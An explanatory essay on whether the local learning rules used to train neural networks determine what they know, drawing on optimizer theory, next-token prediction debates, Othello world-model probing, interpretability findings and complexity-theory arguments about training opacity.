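# Do local learning rules determine what a trained AI system knows?

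## What is a local learning rule, and what would it mean for it to determine knowledge?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its inputs are also numbers, such as codes for the words of a text. Small computing elements called units (or neurons) multiply the inputs by weights, add up the products and pass each sum through a simple non-linear function. Each layer of units passes its results to the next, and the last layer produces the output, such as a probability for each possible next word. The weights usually start out random, and training changes them a little at a time by repeatedly applying one short formula, the learning rule.

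*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek, describes two models that illustrate the current scale of training. The larger model has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) in its main training run. The smaller one has 284 billion weights and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, in batches of at most 75.5 million. The rule is applied once per batch, so it was applied more than 420,000 times to the smaller model.

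Systems trained this way write software and prove theorems, though the rule contains no term for either. Someone might still infer from the rule that the system must be shallow, because each correction is small and short-sighted, or that the engineers must know what the system learned, because they wrote the rule. Whether any such inference works depends on what "local", "knowledge" and "determine" mean, and people use each word in more than one way.

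### One update, term by term

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network is. This is the loss. For a single example it might be the squared difference between the network's output and the desired output. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope tells how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone rose slightly. The basic learning rule, gradient descent, is then

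w ← w − η∇L

Here w is the whole list of weights, L is the loss and ∇L is the gradient. The minus sign makes each weight move in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η (eta) is a small positive number that scales the step; DeepSeek used 0.00027 for most of the smaller model's training. The arrow means "replace the old weights with the result". If raising one weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.002, the slope is 2, and with η = 0.01 the rule lowers that weight by 0.02. One update corrects all the weights at once, using each weight's own slope.

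Backpropagation computes all the slopes at once. It runs the network forwards to get its output, then works backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. Training on a large dataset almost always uses minibatches, which are small random samples, because calculating the loss on the whole dataset before each update would take too much computation. Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced Adam, which replaces each raw slope with a running average of recent slopes and divides that average by a measure of the slopes' recent size, so that every weight gets its own step length.

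According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a variant called AdamW was the default for nearly a decade, and a newer rule, Muon, is its first serious challenger. Muon evens out the averaged slopes for a whole table of weights so that the step has about the same strength in every direction. DeepSeek trained most parts of its V4 models with Muon and the rest with AdamW, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps Muon with refinements. These rules differ in ways that matter later, but they all measure the slope at the current weights and then take a step.

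Anyone running the training can record every weight and every slope. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of any deep learning system: an architecture (the layout of the network), data, a task expressed as a loss, and a learning rule. It includes the random starting weights in the learning rule. That is a reasonable convention, but here it would credit the rule with whatever the starting weights contribute, so it is better to keep the two separate.

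### Four senses of "local"

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) say in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that modern machine learning relies on an "iterative local learning rule". Neuroscientists mostly mean something narrower by "local learning rule". The term covers at least four ideas.

A learning rule can be local in weight space. The gradient describes how the loss behaves near the current weights and is a poor guide to weights far away. Kingma and Ba built this into Adam, whose step size sets an approximate limit on how far any weight moves in one update. They suggest a default step size of 0.001 and interpret the limit as defining a region outside which the current gradient carries too little information.

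A rule can also be local in time. Each update depends on the current weights and has no term for where training will end up. Adam is slightly less local because its updates also depend on running averages of past gradients and their squares. With the default settings, these averages cover roughly the last ten steps for gradients and the last thousand for squared gradients.

Locality in data means that each update uses only one batch of data. If that batch contains only arithmetic, any change the update makes to the model's French is a side effect, which a quantity called the tangent kernel measures.

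The strictest sense of "local" concerns the wiring and comes from the study of brains. A synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, can presumably respond only to signals physically present at that synapse. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when the cell on one side repeatedly helps to fire the cell on the other. In *A Theory of Local Learning*, Baldi and Sadowski (2015) first specify which variables count as local, then define a local learning rule as any formula for the weight change that uses only those variables. The simplest version of Hebb's rule makes the change proportional to the product of the two cells' activities, both of which are available at the synapse.

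In backpropagation, the change in a connection's strength is proportional to the activity of the sending unit times an error signal at the receiving unit. Baldi and Sadowski point out that whether this rule is local depends on whether the error signal counts as a local variable. This is more than a choice of definition, because the error signal has to come from somewhere. In *Formalizing locality for normative synaptic plasticity models* (2023), Bredenberg, Williams and colleagues worked out what a synapse would need to follow this rule. Each unit must receive its own error signal, and the backward pass must use the same connection strengths as the forward pass, as if every synapse had a matching copy on a return path. They regard these assumptions as biologically implausible.

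*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made backpropagation famous. It states that local computations in parallel hardware could carry out the procedure, but that the procedure was not a plausible model of learning in brains. Muon is even further from the strict standard, because the change to one weight depends on the slopes of all the others in its table.

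Gradient descent with backpropagation is local in weight space, in time and in data, but not strictly local in the wiring. The error signal at a unit deep inside the network sums up how that unit affects the final output through everything in between, so a small step can depend on information from the whole network. Baldi and Sadowski argue that in a deep network, rules without any backward channel for such a signal can learn interesting features but not complex input-output functions. "Local" describes how a computer works out each update, and does not by itself limit what several hundred thousand updates add up to.

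### Two senses of "knowledge"

The 1986 paper also has a good small example of knowledge in a network. Rumelhart and colleagues drew two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees contain 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt Jennifer", and they counted the network as knowing a fact if it produced the third term when given the first two. Knowledge in this sense is a capability, something the trained model can reliably do. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, the network completed the other four correctly.

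They also examined the network's internal units. The input gave each person a separate unit, so it did not mark anyone as old or young, English or Italian. Yet the weights of six units between the input and the later layers had come to encode such features. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. This is knowledge as internal representation, meaning how the network encodes and uses information. Here the representation explains the capability, since a network that gives matching people in the two trees similar codes can apply a fact about one tree to the other. But a test of outputs does not by itself reveal the representation, because two networks could pass the same test with different representations.

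Neither sense settles where the knowledge comes from. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses "knowledge" to mean structured information, including facts and rules, that a learning system extracts from a pre-existing environment. On that view, the knowledge of who Colin's aunts are came from the family tree, and the learning rule put it into the weights.

### Three senses of "determine"

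The weakest claim is that the rule fixes the outcome once every input is given, so two runs with the same architecture, the same data in the same order, the same starting weights and the same settings must end with the same final weights. This is close to trivial, since training is a computer program, though "every input" has to include the order in which the computer adds numbers. Computers round their results, so adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and chips that work in parallel do not always add in the same order. DeepSeek's engineers had to write special software to keep the order fixed so that repeated runs match bit for bit.

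Prediction is a stronger requirement than fixing the outcome. It means that someone who has all those inputs could say what the trained model will be like without running the training, or at least with much less work. The inputs can fix the outcome without making it predictable in this sense. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic that a predictive theory is coming, attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity, since all the equations are visible but their joint behaviour is still hard to work out.

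The remaining claim is that the learning rule matters more than the data, the architecture or the starting point in explaining what the model learned. A photocopier's mechanism determines every copy once the original is on the glass, but no one would use the mechanism to explain the text. Testing the claim requires changing one of these factors while holding the others fixed, then checking how the result differs. Pascanu and colleagues defend a milder version, in which the choice of rule shapes the solution alongside architecture and data and deserves more attention than it gets. This version is much easier to believe, and evidence for it should not count as evidence for the stronger claim.

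Each of the three claims can be about capabilities or internal representations, so "the learning rule determines what the system knows" has at least six readings. Some could be true while others are false, so the following sections test them separately.

### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example is a network with one input x, one hidden unit and two weights, a and b. The hidden unit computes a·x, and the output multiplies that by b to give a·b·x. The only training example has input x = 1 and target output 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed this system as the simplest case of a deep network.

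The slope for a is (ab − 1)·b and the slope for b is (ab − 1)·a. If a starts at 0.5 and b at 0.1, with η = 0.1, the product is 0.05, so ab − 1 = −0.95 and the slopes are −0.095 and −0.475. Subtracting a tenth of each slope from its weight gives new weights of 0.5095 and 0.1475. The smaller weight moved five times as far because each slope is proportional to the other weight. The product reaches 0.42 after ten updates, 0.86 after twenty, and 0.98 after thirty.

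We can find the end point without computing any of these steps. When an update is very small, it changes a² and b² by the same amount, because the change in each is 2ab times the same factor. The difference a² − b² therefore stays constant, as Saxe and colleagues derive from a symmetry of the loss. Here it starts at 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. At the end ab must equal 1, and the only positive weights that satisfy both conditions are about (1.062, 0.942). The steps in the actual run, with η = 0.1, are slightly too large for the difference to stay exactly constant. It drifts from 0.24 to 0.22, and the weights end at (1.057, 0.946).

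If training instead starts at (−0.5, −0.1), each step mirrors the corresponding step in the previous run, and the weights end near (−1.06, −0.94). The network computes the same function as before because the two minus signs cancel, but the hidden unit's value has the opposite sign for every input. The two networks therefore have the same capability. Whether they differ in internal knowledge is debatable, since a flipped sign is a very shallow difference.

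If the weights start at (0.5, −0.5), the network learns nothing. The first update gives (0.4375, −0.4375), and both weights keep shrinking towards zero. The loss falls at every step, from 0.78 towards 0.5. At (0, 0) the network outputs 0 for every input, and both slopes are zero, so the rule makes no further change, although better weights exist on either side. Saxe and colleagues note that this trap is unstable. If the weights start at (0.5, −0.499) instead, they stay near zero for several dozen updates, and then the network learns the task. Random starting weights almost never balance so exactly, and Rumelhart and colleagues recommended small random weights to break such symmetries.

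The same rule and dataset have produced three outcomes, and we can tell from the starting weights which one will occur. With small steps, the sum a + b never changes sign. If it starts positive, training ends at the positive solution; if it starts negative, training ends at the negative one; and if it is exactly zero, the weights collapse. So in this network the rule fixes the outcome given the inputs, and we can predict that outcome without training. The strong comparative claim fails, because only the starting point differed between the three runs.

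The rule still matters, though. Suppose a different rule used the sign of each slope but ignored its size, as Adam does when its averaging is switched off. From (0.5, 0.1), both weights would rise by equal amounts, a − b would stay at 0.4, and training would end near (1.22, 0.82). The function is the same again, but this time the learning rule accounts for the difference in weights.

Bigger networks have constants similar to a² − b². For networks with many layers but no non-linear functions, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives the general form, in which a comparable difference between the weight tables of neighbouring layers stays constant under very small steps. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a version for individual neurons, in which the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing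 weights does not change.

*Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) proves that, for the standard kinds of network it covers, the conservation laws already in the literature are the only independent ones, so there are no others to help determine where training ends in those networks. In the two-weight network, one conserved number and the condition ab = 1 leave a single positive end point. But a neuron in a large model may have thousands of weights and only one conserved number between them, so in large networks these laws rule out most end points and still leave a vast number possible.

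## Does training to predict the next word limit what a model can know?

A popular argument about the limits of training is based on the training task rather than the weights. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, spend most of their training predicting the next token of existing text. Critics conclude that such a model can hold only statistics about which words tend to follow which.

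The argument that next-word prediction limits what a model can know depends on the loss and the data. It doesn't depend on the learning rule, since gradient descent would apply the same update rule to X-rays or chess positions. The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p was 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if p was 0.01, it is 4.61. Training lowers the average loss over trillions of tokens, and the loss formula has no term for truth or for the world outside the text.

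### Text without the world

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that the limit comes from the training data. They define form as the observable marks or sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a model trained only on text cannot learn this relation from any amount of text, because its data includes the expressions but not what speakers use them to convey.

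Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the line and impersonates one of the speakers. It can manage small talk, but when the other speaker describes a catapult for coconuts, it can only repeat a compliment it has seen before. When she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it cannot help. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

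Bender and Koller's example about the programming language Java is more precise. Suppose a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never sees a program run. Bender and Koller argue that it could not work out what a program does, because the code comes without inputs and outputs. They concede that real code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a particular input. But they think a learner could use these tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

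That last step is doubtful because a unit test is also text, and a model predicting the next token of a test file has to predict the expected output. It gets a lower loss if it can work out what the program returns, and it needs no special equipment to do so. Ordinary writing contains many similar pairs, such as a recipe followed by a complaint about the result.

Gomes and Shyam (2024) make the general version of this reply in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*. People have spent centuries writing down what they observed, so text carries a great deal of information about the world. Knowledge also doesn't require direct contact with the thing known, because what someone already knows can serve as evidence for more. Historians, for example, know about Caesar without having met him. This is a good reply, but it shows only that the information is in the text, not that a network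 extracts it.

Bender and Koller's argument also has a narrower scope than its popular versions. They exempt systems whose training data go beyond form, and developers now train chatbots on pictures, human ratings and the results of running code. They also acknowledge that if a model trained on separate texts in two languages could translate accurately between them, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest this might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. If so, a model's success at a task is no evidence against their argument, which is then no longer about what models can do.

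### Marks of the training task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, make a claim that experiments can test. They do not say that language models are incapable of anything in particular. They say that the training task makes some problems harder than others, and that we can work out which ones in advance. (Autoregression is the technical name for predicting each item in a sequence from the earlier ones.)

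The argument uses Bayes' rule. If a model has to decode a message in which every letter has been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet, the probability of an answer is proportional to how well it fits the letters multiplied by how common it is as text. Only one answer fits exactly, so a perfect decoder can ignore how common each answer is. An imperfect decoder still has several candidates. If the right answer fits the letters three times as well as a rival sentence, but the rival is ten times as common in ordinary writing, the rival gets the higher probability.

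To test this, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a less probable version of each by swapping in unlikely words of the same length, then shuffled that version to make a very improbable one. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the improbable ones. Asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not.

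The frequency of the task mattered as well. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. In a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, which puzzle forums use to hide spoilers, it correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With the much rarer shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The mistake is fluent English, as the argument from Bayes' rule predicts.

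These percentages don't show how accurate current models are, but the pattern persisted after GPT-4. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same group tested o1, a model that OpenAI had optimised for reasoning. It did far better than GPT-4, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the right answer was probable text. The effect of task frequency was smaller and appeared mainly on harder problems and in the number of tokens o1 used.

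This is good evidence that some things about a finished model can be predicted from its training conditions, without following the training itself. McCoy and colleagues base their predictions on the task, the data and the architecture, but not on the formula for the update. The effects they found are differences in difficulty, so they set no upper limit on what a model can learn.

### A task is not a mechanism

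In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander argues against inferring how a system works from what it was trained to do. He compares training with evolution. Natural selection produced human brains by favouring people who survived and reproduced, but someone using their brain to do a sum is not thinking about reproduction. He adds that, on a leading theory in neuroscience, brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input, which would make a person a "next-token predictor" at the same level of description as a language model.

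His example from inside a model is a study in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined how its model Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. This is purely a next-token task, but word statistics help little because the answer depends on how many characters the line already contains. The researchers found that Claude encodes the count as a position along a curve in six dimensions and compares quantities by rotating such curves, a method nobody could have guessed from the loss formula.

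The analogy shows that training a model to predict words does not imply that it contains only word statistics. Alexander also believes that models and people both do something like ordinary thinking above this low-level machinery, but the analogy cannot establish that. Evolution produced brains that do arithmetic and also moths that circle lamps, so someone has to examine the result of a particular training process to find out what it produced.

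### What a low loss requires

There is still reason to expect a model to learn more than word statistics. Suppose two players play noughts and crosses on squares numbered 1 to 9, picking empty squares at random until the grid is full and ignoring any wins. The record of a game is nine digits. A predictor that uses only how common each digit is must give each one a probability of 1/9, for an average loss of 2.20 per move. If it also uses the previous move, it can rule out one digit, which lowers the average to 2.09. It can reach the lowest possible average, 1.42, only if it determines which squares are still empty.

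If the game stops when someone gets three in a row, the best predictor must also give the right probability to "game over". That probability depends on who holds each square and which squares form a line. The record contains neither fact, but both are part of the process that produced it, so a predictor that doesn't account for them has a higher loss.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of a doctor's note saying that a bat farmer came in with a cough and then developed a fever. The doctor only had to record what happened, while a model predicting the note has to anticipate it. A crude model can guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough", but to keep improving it would need something like a theory of the disease. Prediction can therefore require more knowledge than the writer had, so the skill of the people who wrote the training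 text does not obviously limit what a model can know.

But a low loss does not prove that a network contains such a theory. A table listing all 362,880 possible orders of play would predict the first version of the game perfectly without containing anything like a grid. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) uses the philosopher Martin Davies's distinction between conforming to a rule and having tacit knowledge of it. A system conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule. It has tacit knowledge of the rule if some structure inside it corresponds to the rule and causes those outputs. Budding cites an image classifier that correctly labelled pictures of horses because every horse picture in its dataset carried a watermark. The classifier conformed to the right rule on those pictures without having tacit knowledge of it.

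### Reading and changing the board

Researchers can distinguish conformity from tacit knowledge by changing a model's internal structure and checking whether its output changes to match. Li, Hopkins and colleagues did this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with the board game Othello. A player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs across the board, but a game's record lists only the squares played.

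Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million records of Othello games with random legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, they trained another network only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, then tested it on games that began with the fourth. Its error rate was 0.02%. When they trained on about 140,000 championship games instead, the error rate was about 5%. Changing the data therefore changed the error rate several hundredfold with the same learning rule.

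The researchers then looked for the board inside the network by training a probe, a small separate network, to read the state of each square from the main network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares. This result would be meaningless if the probe had worked out the board for itself, so they tried the same kind of probe on an untrained network, where it was wrong about 26% of squares.

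To test whether the network used this internal board, the researchers altered its internal activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network continue. If it was using the board, its top predictions should match the legal moves in the altered position. The mismatches averaged 2.68 without the alteration and 0.12 with it. The method also worked for positions that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 mismatches. Stored move sequences cannot explain this result, because no training game could have contained those positions.

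Li and colleagues could not read the board well with a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the network's activity. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and a linear probe that uses those labels reads the board almost perfectly. A 2024 analysis, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, found that the network computes the board with many separate rules, each covering a small region, rather than with the single general procedure a programmer would write.

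Othello is a small, closed world, and the evidence from full-sized language models is patchier. Budding describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues found where a language model stored the association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, and changed the city to Berlin. The model's answers to related questions changed to match. For example, it placed the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to the tower. Editing a stored string of words probably wouldn't have changed those other answers.

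Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a case of planning. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and traced the activity that led to the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Internal features that stand for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted features for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to that word.

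So a system that outputs one word at a time can choose a later word first and build towards it. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been fine-tuned, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of next-token training. The Othello networks were not fine-tuned, so they provide clearer evidence about next-token training.

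### Good orbits and bad forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues report a case with the opposite result. They trained a network of the same general type as a language model to predict the next positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in orbits it had not seen. These orbits all follow Newton's law of gravity, which says that the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

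To find out whether the network had learned anything like that law, they fine-tuned it on a small amount of data to output the force on a planet, which it did badly. They then ran its predicted forces through a program that searches for a simple formula to fit a set of numbers. The formulas did not resemble Newton's, and they were different for each sample of solar systems. The network behaved as if it had a collection of local tricks for extending orbits.

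This seriously weakens the idea that accurate prediction guarantees knowledge of the underlying process. It is consistent with the noughts and crosses example, though. A predictor has to track the distinctions that change its predictions, and the force law was not clearly one of them. Kepler described planetary orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, and someone who knows only the shape of an orbit and the planet's speed along it can predict the next position without a concept of force. Training on orbits therefore did little to make the network learn the force law.

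The same paper reports a similar result for Othello. When Vafa and colleagues adapted a trained network to reconstruct the board, it sometimes produced a wrong board that allowed the same next moves as the right one. Li and colleagues had shown that such a network contains information about the board and that this information affects its moves. Vafa and colleagues used a harder test, which checks whether the network relies on the full board when it learns a new task from a few examples. A network can pass Li's test and fail this one, so saying that it "has a world model" doesn't describe either result precisely enough.

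### A new theorem

A model that could only recombine familiar word sequences should do worst at producing a new, correct argument for a conclusion that most experts reject. In October 2026 an AI model produced such an argument about 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science. A 3-SAT problem has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The task is to find out whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

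The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no method can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). According to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it about 25 years ago, and hundreds of studies relied on it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as problems get larger. The algorithm also solves the harder problem of counting how many choices work.

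An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result has a version in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. No existing text contained this algorithm. The effects of training that McCoy and colleagues describe would, if anything, have made the model more likely to repeat the familiar statement that no such algorithm exists.

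The case is evidence of a capability, but the internal representation behind it remains unknown. Impagliazzo told AFP that a human who solves a problem also shares the thought process behind the solution, which is often more valuable than the solution. The case also does not refute Bender and Koller's argument, because a computer can check a formal proof by its form alone, without relating any symbol to the outside world.

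Next-word prediction alone can fail to teach a task that a model can learn with further training. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and weight updates make the high-scoring ones more likely. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The training text mixes long demonstrations that show the working with short ones that do not. For a simple class of models, the paper proves that training to predict this text fails to teach the task, but that reinforcement learning afterwards succeeds when it rewards a correct chain of thought, the working that the model writes out.

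The 3-SAT result therefore cannot show how far next-word prediction would have got alone. It does bear on the broader suspicion that a simple, short-sighted learning rule must produce a shallow system. Reinforcement learning changes what the loss rewards, but the weights still change by small, local steps, and many such steps produced a model that could refute the hypothesis.

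## Does knowing the training procedure amount to knowing what was learned?

Engineers can write the program that trains a system without knowing what the system learned, because they don't choose its weights. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), researchers have no idea how to pick good values for the weights in advance.

Research on complex systems offers a general account of how people can understand every step of a process without knowing where it will lead. The account is partly right, but some writers draw stronger conclusions from it than it supports.

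### Simple rules without a shortcut

In his classic paper *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same few fundamental laws, but he denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and work out the rest of science. Large collections of particles behave in ways that call for new concepts and new laws, so biology is not just applied chemistry.

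A cellular automaton is a much smaller example. It is a grid of cells that all change together at each step, following one fixed rule about their neighbours. In the best-known one, John Conway's Game of Life, every cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

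Two patterns of five live cells behave very differently under this rule. The glider returns to its original shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal, so we can work out without running the program that it will be 1,000 squares along the diagonal after 4,000 steps. The R-pentomino spreads out into changing shapes and settles down only after 1,103 steps, when it has 116 live cells. The only known way to get those two numbers is to apply the rule 1,103 times.

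In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau calls a large-scale property weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale facts and rules, but only by simulation, which means working through the steps. He intends this as a formal claim about which derivations exist, so even a calculator of unlimited power would have to go through the steps. The R-pentomino is an example, because the rule of the Game of Life fixes what happens to it but gives no shorter way to predict the result. If training is like this, the training procedure fixes what a network learns, but no one can predict what that is without working through the training.

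### A network in training as a complex system

The computer scientist John Holland popularised the term "complex adaptive system" for a system of many interacting parts that adapt or learn. Economies and brains are standard examples. A gas also has many interacting parts, but its molecules don't adapt. *Large Language Models and Emergence*, by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, counts language models among the adaptive systems because their structure comes largely from the complicated data they take in.

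The philosopher James Ladyman and the physicist Karoline Wiesner have proposed conditions that every complex system must meet, and a network in training seems to meet them. It has many elements (its units) and even more connections between them. Control is decentralised in that each weight changes according to its own slope and no central plan coordinates the changes. There is feedback because every update alters the signals that shape later ones. The network is also open to its surroundings, since data and error signals keep arriving from outside.

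A beehive meets the same conditions. When the hive gets too hot, each bee responds to the heat it feels, and together the bees cool the hive without any bee directing the others. The comparison is weakest on decentralised control, because a bee responds to local conditions, whereas backpropagation gives each unit an error signal that depends on the whole network's output.

The beehive also shows that calling something a "complex system" doesn't settle whether it is predictable, so the argument needs something more specific. A beekeeper can predict that the part of the hive where the young develop will be at about 35°C, even though nobody can predict where a particular bee will be in an hour.

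### Starting weights, feedback and data

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) treat training as a dynamical system, which consists of a set of possible states and a rule that takes the system from one state to the next. The state is the current list of weights, the learning rule updates it, and the training data is the environment. Stein and Raidl then ask whether training has three properties that make natural complex systems hard to understand.

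One is sensitivity to the starting state. Stein and Raidl illustrate it with the logistic map, a formula that biologists use to model populations. If this year's population is x, as a fraction of the maximum, next year's is r·x·(1 − x), where r is the growth rate. With r = 4, starting values of 0.51 and 0.52 give 0.9996 and 0.9984 after one step, 0.099 and 0.357 after five, and 0.530 and 0.996 after ten.

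Their evidence that networks behave similarly concerns the method for drawing the random starting weights, not the exact values drawn. They cite He and colleagues, whose network failed to learn with one method but learned with another that differed only in the spread of the random numbers. In Glorot and Bengio's experiments, a change of this kind moved the error rate on new examples by up to 12 percentage points. A bad method can push units into a range where their output barely responds to their input, which makes the slopes tiny and learning very slow.

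These effects are large, but they are poor examples of unpredictability, because both groups found their better methods by calculating how signal size changes from layer to layer. Engineers still use the resulting formulas. How much a trained model depends on the seed is a separate question, which researchers have studied by repeating training runs.

More than any other property, feedback rules out a formula for the whole of training. Each weight moves according to its slope, which depends on all the other weights, and every update changes those weights. Stein and Raidl compare this to predators and prey. The number of prey affects how often hunts succeed, and each successful hunt reduces the number of prey.

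The two-weight network had this feedback too, but we could still calculate its end point from a conserved quantity. For realistic networks, nobody has a usable formula for how the weights develop, so researchers run experiments and generalise from them. Stein and Raidl point out that this approach has the ordinary weaknesses of statistical research. Experimenters tend to design tests that favour their own methods and often define important concepts badly.

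The last property is sensitivity to data. Some sensitivity is the purpose of training, but the order of the data can matter too. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment in which Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. How well it classified new images depended on whether they first trained it on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and on when they switched to the harder shapes.

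Koh and Liang changed a single training image in a way that people could not see. After training on the altered image, the model changed its answers on 16 of 30 test images. Koh and Liang had calculated the change using a method that estimates how altering a training image will alter the model's later answers. Stein and Raidl rightly conclude that nobody could have anticipated the effect by looking at the data, but the experiment is also evidence that people can sometimes predict such effects by calculation.

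Stein and Raidl also concede that sensitivity undermines weather forecasts for a reason that doesn't apply to machine learning. Forecasters can't measure today's weather exactly, and small measurement errors grow. A machine-learning researcher has the exact starting weights, the data and the update formula, so there is no measurement error. But the researcher lacks what the philosopher Johannes Lenhard calls pragmatic understanding, the ability to foresee the general character of an outcome without doing the full calculation, and to control it.

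Their thesis is therefore that people are bad at anticipating what training will do, which is a more modest claim than the comparison with chaos suggests. Stein and Raidl add that some of this difficulty may be permanent, because a network without these three properties would no longer learn as networks do. But people can get better at foreseeing a property's effects even when it is essential to learning, as they did with the starting weights.

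### Computations that nobody can shorten

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process "computationally irreducible" if nobody can find its outcome with less work than it takes to run it. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* he argues that machine learning depends on such processes, and supports this with experiments on systems much simpler than a neural network.

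In one experiment, Wolfram used a row of cells with three possible colours, where a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 27 combinations, so a complete rule is a list of 27 outcomes. He wanted a rule whose pattern would grow from a single coloured cell, survive for exactly 40 steps and then die out. He changed one outcome at a time at random and discarded any change that took the lifetime further from 40. This process found such rules, and different random sequences of changes led to different ones. None of the rules used a mechanism that an engineer would recognise.

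In a related experiment, the cells could follow either of two rules, depending on their position and the step, and the goal was a pattern that lasted 50 steps. A person could construct a simple solution by placing the second rule at one well-chosen point. The random changes usually found a more complicated solution that also lasted 50 steps. Wolfram concludes that training picks out complicated processes that happen to give the right results rather than building understandable mechanisms, so in general nobody will be able to explain how a trained system works except by tracing its steps.

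This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Wolfram expects, but does not prove, that the processes his method finds are irreducible. He also used random changes, whereas real training follows gradients. In networks trained with gradient descent, researchers have found some solutions that look like the untidy ones Wolfram describes, such as the Othello network's many small rules. They have also found mechanisms that people can describe even though nobody designed them, such as Claude's method of counting characters along a curve.

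His conclusion is also about the finished system, while Stein and Raidl focus on the training run. A run that nobody could have predicted may still end in a network that is easy to describe, and the reverse is also possible.

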